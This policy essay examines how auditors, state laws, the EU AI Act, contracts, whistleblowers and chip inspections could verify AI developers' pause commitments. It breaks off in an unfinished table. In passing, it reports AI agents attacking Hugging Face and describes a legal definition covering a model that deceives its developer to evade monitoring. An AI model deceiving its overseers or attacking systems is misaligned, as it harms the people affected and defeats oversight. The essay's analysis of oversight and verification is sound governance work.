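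Anthropic has also held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, since January 2025. Certifiers for this kind of standard check whether a company has a working system for identifying and managing risks, not whether it held back a particular model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. The best evidence on whether that matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay their own auditors for yearly pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants.

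About half the plants kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard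 deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Pollution is much easier to audit than AI safety. A second inspector can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, whereas two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The regulator in Gujarat could also fine or close a plant, which gave the owners a reason to care about an honest report.

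Still, a developer that picks its auditor has the same power over it that the factory owners had, because it can hire a different one next year. The auditor may also want other business from the developer. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and US law has since banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. The large professional firms already have close ties with AI developers. Deloitte announced plans in October 2025 to give Claude to more than 470,000 employees. Two months later, Accenture, which now works with Anthropic as an evaluator, announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. A firm that sells services built on Claude would have a financial reason not to report that Anthropic had broken its promises, though neither arrangement proves bias.

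Assigning auditors at random would be harder with six companies than with 473 plants. Suppose five organisations can do the work and two must withdraw from an audit because of conflicts of interest. A draw among the other three would still stop the developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with a new contract. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the fund could pay every auditor a set rate. Somebody independent of the developers would have to run the draw and the fund, and the accord doesn't assign that job to anyone.

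Repeat checks may transfer best to AI, and companies could still choose their auditors. Unlike smoke, training logs and committee minutes can be examined again later, provided the company has to keep them. A second team could re-examine a random tenth of an auditor's work and publish how often it disagreed. An auditor who expected this would have less reason to overlook an awkward log entry.

### Cost and secrecy

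Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that compliance reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. Cost looks like the smallest of these problems for the companies that signed the accord. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.1% of a $10 billion computing budget. These figures are invented, but more realistic ones wouldn't change the conclusion much. The fee would take a larger share of a smaller developer's budget, which is a reason to match the depth of an audit to the danger of the models.

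Skilled auditors are scarcer than money, and several companies are about to look for them at once. Demand should rise again in 2028, when Illinois starts to require annual audits. Accounting firms could supply many of the people needed to check dates, approvals and logs, leaving the few specialists to judge whether the tests and safeguards were good enough. Delay is also a drawback if an audit has to finish before each release. Auditors could avoid much of that delay by examining records as the company produces them and saving their full attention for decisions that trigger a pause commitment.

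Trump doubted that outsiders could do the work, because the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. His objection is fair for judging whether a model is safe, which the developers often can't do either. It is much less convincing for checking a pause, because an auditor can read records of computing jobs without understanding what the model learned.

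The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection, since an auditor that served several developers could leak one company's methods to another or have them all stolen. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and taking no data away. They can also publish less than evaluators need to, because saying whether a company kept a clear promise reveals little about how it trains its models. But the public would then have to trust the auditor's verdict, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

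### Licensed verifiers and a standards body

Governments could decide who is fit to audit. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed body, and the government would withdraw the licence from any body that failed. Private bodies could pay staff more than a government agency and update their methods faster. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how such a system turns out.

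Licensing alone doesn't remove auditors' incentive to please the customers who pay them. New York licenses thousands of private garages to test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose which one to use. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles more often, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. If AI developers could choose among licensed verifiers, more competition might make the verifiers more lenient too. A licence would protect the public only if the government regularly checked the verifiers' work or chose which verifier each developer used.

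A government could also do the assessing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models before release, so a government service could build on that work. It would be independent of the companies but subject to political pressure. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, so government assessors might hesitate to recommend a long pause to him.

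Whoever does the audits will need a common standard, or six companies will each pass a different test. An industry standards body has been under discussion since Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July 2026. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Developers know the most about what works, and a shared standard would at least let outsiders compare developers. But Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that AI providers are increasingly replacing regulators in setting the standards for their own systems. Even an honest audit would reveal little if the companies had written the standard so that they would all pass.

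The US chemical industry adopted a self-regulatory code called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. Members faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the code, so it may have attracted companies that mostly wanted a better reputation.

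US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced teams to inspect every plant and gives each one a confidential grade, which the plants' insurer takes into account. The operators had a strong reason to take the inspections seriously, because another accident anywhere could have ended the industry. AI developers may be in a similar position after the attack on Hugging Face, although they compete far more directly than electricity companies in different states.

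Even this institute needed a regulator's backing. Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then bluntly told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and the top executives left.

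## Can laws, contracts and whistleblowers expose a broken promise?

At Peach Bottom, the owner acted only after a regulator with legal powers stepped in. No American regulator can inspect AI developers or shut down their work in the same way. Three states have instead given some legal force to the safety frameworks that developers write.

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. A large developer chooses its own rules, but it must publish them, follow them and tell the truth about following them. Publication gives outsiders a fixed text to compare with the company's conduct. Because the company must follow that text, departing from it is illegal as well as embarrassing. The ban on false statements is meant to stop the company from hiding a departure. If a company promised in its published rules to stop a training run but secretly continued it,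 it would break the law by continuing, and again if it announced that it had stopped.

### What California requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies its full duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and the risks of internal use.

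The law sets no minimum standard for a developer's thresholds or safeguard reviews. A developer must describe how it defines its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, but it doesn't have to stop if the review goes badly. A pause commitment becomes enforceable only if the developer chooses to include it in its framework.

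Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers. Holding back a major model for a few weeks could easily cost more, so bad publicity and a possible investigation probably deter companies more than the fine does. The law also excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

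An investigation doesn't quickly produce evidence either. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents on 29 September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When the state sued in November, the Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

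*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to end the risky activities. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified. A court can force OpenAI to hand over records, but this may take months or years.

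### What the state learns about internal use and incidents

SB 53 covers some internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise find very hard to observe. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials might therefore discover that a company is heavily using a model it said it had held back, but the public would find out only if officials acted on the information or somebody leaked it.

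The developer also writes the summaries, so officials see its conclusions without the test results behind them. If a company redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. That rule may help later investigators more than the summaries do.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than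 $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the state's complaint. Even so, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity for outside assessment.

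### The missing risk tiers

A later allegation against OpenAI is easier to check than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on the meaning of one requirement. In May 2026, the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the new legal requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign it one of three tiers for each.

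OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. In September, the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would be a weak defence, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, and of their results, by the time it releases a new model. The law works best when it requires disclosures like these, which anyone can look for without understanding how the models work. But even if OpenAI published the tiers, outsiders would still have to trust the tests behind them.

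### Complying by promising less

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer that is about to violate its framework from weakening the framework first. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low minimum standard, because a company can adopt whatever voluntary plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model without a particular filter, and the filter isn't ready. The company deletes the requirement on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. It then has until 31 March to publish the new wording, and until it does, outsiders would be comparing the release with a rule the company has already dropped. A court might refuse to accept an unpublished amendment, but the statute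 doesn't settle the point. The statute also doesn't let the state reject a justification as unconvincing.

The law does prevent a company from excusing a violation by changing its framework afterward. If it released the model on 2 March and deleted the requirement on 3 March, it would already have broken its framework, and the dated text and the release date would be enough to prove it.

Companies can also keep their boldest promises out of the document they publish to comply with the law. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the first document as part of the second. Anthropic likewise published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53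 in December 2025, two months before it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Even if the commitment had stayed in that policy, California might not have been able to enforce it. The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The bigger difference is that New York will have a new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that can write detailed rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce parts of the law. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, adds that private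 citizens can't sue under the law.

Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that developers will also share the cost of administering these filings. The statement would reveal little about a pause. But an office with its own income and the power to make rules could later require more useful records, such as the date a developer first used a model internally, without a new law.

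Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside body each year to check its compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.

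The audits could help with the problem California's law leaves open, because outsiders would regularly review records the public can't see. But the developer still writes the framework. If it amends a pause commitment so that it only has to "consider" pausing, even an honest auditor would have almost nothing to report afterward.

### Does any law require a pause?

None of the three state laws bans the release of unsafe models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's legislature passed a bill, Senate Bill 1047, that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, but the final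 version doesn't include it.

This may change, as California legislators introduced several new bills on 7 December 2026. One of them, SB 27, would make developers wait before using new models for AI research, limit the share of computing power they spend on that research, and potentially limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

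The European Union comes closest to requiring a pause today. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

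A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It may then go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must first reduce them, for instance by withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. This is a conditional commitment to pause, backed by law. But the company sets and applies the criteria itself, so a developer with a high tolerance for risk might never have to stop.

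The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more ways to check on developers than any American state does. A company must send the office its framework and a report on each model, and must explain changes to the framework. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

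These powers have gaps too. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and it probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own work. The public may see only summaries of the frameworks and reports. The office is therefore much better placed to check whether a company should have held back a model from European customers than whether it stopped training one.

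### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

In the United States, the most specific power to stop a model comes from a deal over corporate structure. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return, OpenAI agreed that a safety and security committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can order safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed that the directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

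The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business, which gives him some independence. The conditions would also still apply if OpenAI changed its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The committee could stop a release even if the company removed every threshold from it.

But OpenAI undertook only to give the committee the power to halt a release, so it would have kept its undertaking even if the committee never stopped a model, as long as the committee had been free to act. Outsiders can check who sits on the committee, but they can't read its minutes or tell whether it considered stopping Astra. Only the two attorneys general can investigate and enforce the conditions, so everybody else has to persuade them to act. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General promised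 that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Contracts and share offerings

A customer or partner could write a pause commitment into a contract, with a right to inspect records and a penalty for resuming early. Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to a similar check. The terms they announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. Such a declaration would have affected Microsoft's rights and revenue, so Microsoft had good reason not to rely on OpenAI's word.

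Few customers have a strong interest in a safety pause, because most are paying for access to the model and a delay hurts them. Governments may value restraint more, but they are customers too. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude, including uses that Anthropic's terms ruled out. A federal contract can even weaken California's checks, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract. Outsiders usually can't read these contracts, and normally only the parties can enforce them.

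Share offerings give many more people a right to sue. Anthropic has filed to go public, and American investors who buy shares in an offering can claim compensation if the registration document misstated something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can also charge companies with misleading investors. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, to settle charges that after a fatal crash it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

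A specific false statement, such as "we stopped training on 7 August", would be much riskier for a company than a claim to take safety seriously, which a court might dismiss as too vague to mislead anyone. Companies also protect themselves with warnings. Anthropic has told investors that it might rewrite its safety policy, so investors would struggle to argue that they had relied on the policy staying the same.

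Investors can recover money only if they lost some. If a company secretly broke a pause commitment, beat its rivals to market and saw its shares rise, its shareholders would have nothing to claim. But governments can sue without showing that investors lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had hidden ChatGPT's risks from users (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

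| Source of the duty | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Who can see whether the company complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework | The state's Attorney General | The public, for published reports; state officials, for summaries on internal use and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The Attorney General and the new state office | The public, for published reports; the new office, for incidents |
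| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same, with yearly audits from 2028 | The state's Attorney General | The auditor; the public, for published results |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Go ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable | The European Commission | The AI Office; the public, for some summaries |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Let the safety committee halt a release | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The committee; the attorneys general, if they investigate |
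| Private or government contract | Whatever the parties agree | The parties | Usually only the parties |
| Share offering | Don't mislead investors on important facts | Investors and the SEC | The public, for the filing; the parties to a lawsuit, for internal records |

### What insiders can reveal

Most of these enforcers need somebody to tell them where to look, because a company chooses what to write down in its documents. An engineer may know that a supposedly paused cluster of chips was running all weekend, and a tester may have heard a manager ask for an easier test.

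The best-documented case is OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, which it announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". After OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported, based on about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

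No public document would have exposed this, because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its chips. Even the insiders couldn't prove a clear breach, because the promise set no schedule within the four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had to give the team 20 units by mid-2027. It could have provided five a year, or almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth. A small allocation after ten months was consistent with the second plan. But the sources' account of refused requests and the disbanding of the team make it hard to believe that OpenAI was following that plan.

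### Secrecy, shares and retaliation

At about the same time, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee's silence meant there was nothing to report.

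Since January, SB 53 has banned some of these restrictions. A developer can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also can't punish the employee for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

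But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The engineer who noticed the busy cluster might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy isn't necessarily illegal.

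SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Federal trade secrets law lets employees reveal secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to a newspaper. The people who told Fortune about the missing chips would have had little protection under either law. Since August 2026, EU law has protected staff who report breaches of the AI Act and, under strict conditions, those who go public.

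Legally protected employees still have reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares in the company, so a report that delayed a model or a share offering could cost them more than their salary. Few companies develop frontier models, so an engineer known for reporting employers may struggle to find another job. Anonymity offers little protection if only five people knew about the training run.

The SEC tries to offset these costs by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A case as large as Boeing's could bring a reward of $20–60 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even if it used the SEC's percentages, an employee could earn at most $300,000 from a single maximum fine.

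Companies can also limit what any one employee knows, as Anthropic did in July when it reduced the number of staff who must see its full Risk Reports. This has good security reasons, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a misleading omission. An engineer may see a training job running without knowing that the company told a regulator it had stopped, and the lawyer who wrote to the regulator may never see the job, so neither could expose the broken promise alone.

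## Could rival companies and governments verify a shared pause?

Rival developers know even less about what a company's computers are doing than its own engineers do, and they have more to lose than the public if they believe a false promise. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and its place among the leading developers, so whether it is willing to pause depends on whether it can see that its rivals have stopped too. Anthropic's two surviving promises to delay its most capable models already depend on what it knows about competitors.

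An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a company might want before pausing. Suppose it values a shared pause at +10 compared with racing, and pausing alone at −20. If p is the chance that its rival will also pause, the company gains on average only when 10p − 20(1 − p) is positive, which means p must be above two-thirds. A good inspection might justify that much confidence, even if an informal promise would not.

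The rival may also prefer to announce a pause and train in secret. If both companies would rather cheat, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better by stopping together. In that case, confidence at the start isn't enough, and each company must also be able to catch cheating and resume its own work before the cheat gains much. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report, that countries face the same problem and that verification can make possible agreements they would otherwise refuse.

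### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research papers. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

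The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to check and decide.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers have paused | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody formally; whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
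| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The same auditor | The same auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least and think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and realistic. A single auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and could tell them all at the same time when a model failed. But it could examine only the models that developers showed it. A contract also can't easily force a developer to stop, because the developer could pay the penalty and carry on.

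The scheme doesn't define what counts as failing a test or which models are "similar", which would cause arguments just when a decision about pausing was needed. If several auditors used different tests, a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

An obvious occasion for such a scheme came in August 2026, when OpenAI took 11 days to tell the public that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. No agreement required OpenAI to warn rivals sooner, or a rival with a similar model to stop.

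### Would a joint pause break competition law?

American law bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A promise among competitors to delay their next products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

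Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four leading developers founded in 2023. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they aren't antitrust experts. Their view may be too optimistic. American courts can treat a set of contracts with one intermediary as an agreement among rivals if each rival signed on the understanding that the others would too. A coordinated pause depends on that understanding.

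A law requiring the pause would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, since companies obeying the same law haven't made a deal with each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements, as it has some other kinds of cooperation. In his September essay, Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

Verification raises a smaller antitrust problem of its own, because competitors who exchange details of their computing power and research plans could use them to coordinate prices or product launches. An auditor could avoid this by collecting the information privately and telling rivals only whether each company had kept to the limit.

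### From a pause to a speed limit

Anthropic raised the subject of a shared slowdown on 4 June 2026. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and that its research institute would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company offered nuclear missile treaties as a loose model but gave few specifics.

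OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. The two positions still overlap, because a pause that binds every company probably needs a law. But OpenAI's position leaves open what companies should do while governments are deciding. OpenAI, too, acted without waiting for a law when it paused work on Astra two months later.

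In July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

Few of them seem to have asked for a stop. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one commentator who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. Pacing may be more attractive, but it is harder to verify. Inspectors can recognise a switched-off data centre fairly easily, but to check a speed limit they must agree on how to measure speed. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, goes further and prefers a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance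 of existential catastrophe per month. Two honest assessors' estimates of that risk could easily differ by a factor of ten.

Amodei's two essays are the most detailed proposals from the head of an AI developer. In September, he set out three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used that time to make models safer.

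In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation. It included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic's six-week security delay pushed the start of pre-training for its next model to January at the earliest.

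If a developer finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so 75% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than these figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He is surely right if the wait is meant to slow progress, though Anthropic described it as an experiment and a small first step.

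The wording he quotes also doesn't clearly cover a nearly finished version of the model that researchers use while training continues, because the 14 days begin after training. To check the promise, a rival would need to know when training ended, which versions existed by then and what each did.

Amodei still opposes a full stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Better verification would weaken the first argument, because democracies could stop without relying on a rival's word, but it wouldn't affect the other two.

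### Who would gain from slowing down?

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to serve its own interests. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic is building a safety narrative that reinforces its market position. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the June statement was a genuine call to slow down.

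The suspicion is reasonable. A shared slowdown tends to keep whoever is ahead in the lead, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But some of Amodei's proposals are odd for a company trying to capture its regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from liability.

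Amodei's motives would matter less if rivals could verify for themselves that companies were obeying the limits. His motives would still matter in setting those limits, because a threshold can favour one company even if everyone obeys it.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Most proposals for verification start with chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that governments can count, and AI chips are far better at AI work than ordinary ones. A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Manufacturers would report sales, owners would report transfers, and inspectors would check the racks in data centres against the register. Countries could also use satellites and intelligence agencies to look for sites missing from it.

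Governments could start on much of this now, because only a few companies make the leading chips. The register would be weakest for chips already sold. Harack and colleagues also warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that gamers own many of them.

A register and inspections can show whether chips are where their owner says they are and whether they are switched on. That is almost enough to verify the crudest kind of pause, in which data centres shut down. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require such a shutdown. With more advanced verification tools, data centres could turn back on and customers could keep using existing models, which would make a pause much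 less disruptive.

### Would 300 inspections find a secret training run?

If the data centres stayed on and a developer secretly trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. The assumed speed is roughly what a well-run Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training. Newer chips are faster, so the same run would need fewer of them.

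Suppose these chips are 1% of a declared fleet of one million. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of them, so the chance that 300 inspections find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If inspectors drew a fresh sample in each of the three months, the chance of missing the run every time would be about 1 in 8,000.

Verifying a pause by inspecting a sample of chips relies on strong assumptions. Every chip must be declared, the sample must be random, and an inspection must always recognise forbidden work. The operator must also be unable to wipe a chip before the inspector looks at it. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

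| Change to the assumptions | Chance that 300 inspections find the run |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
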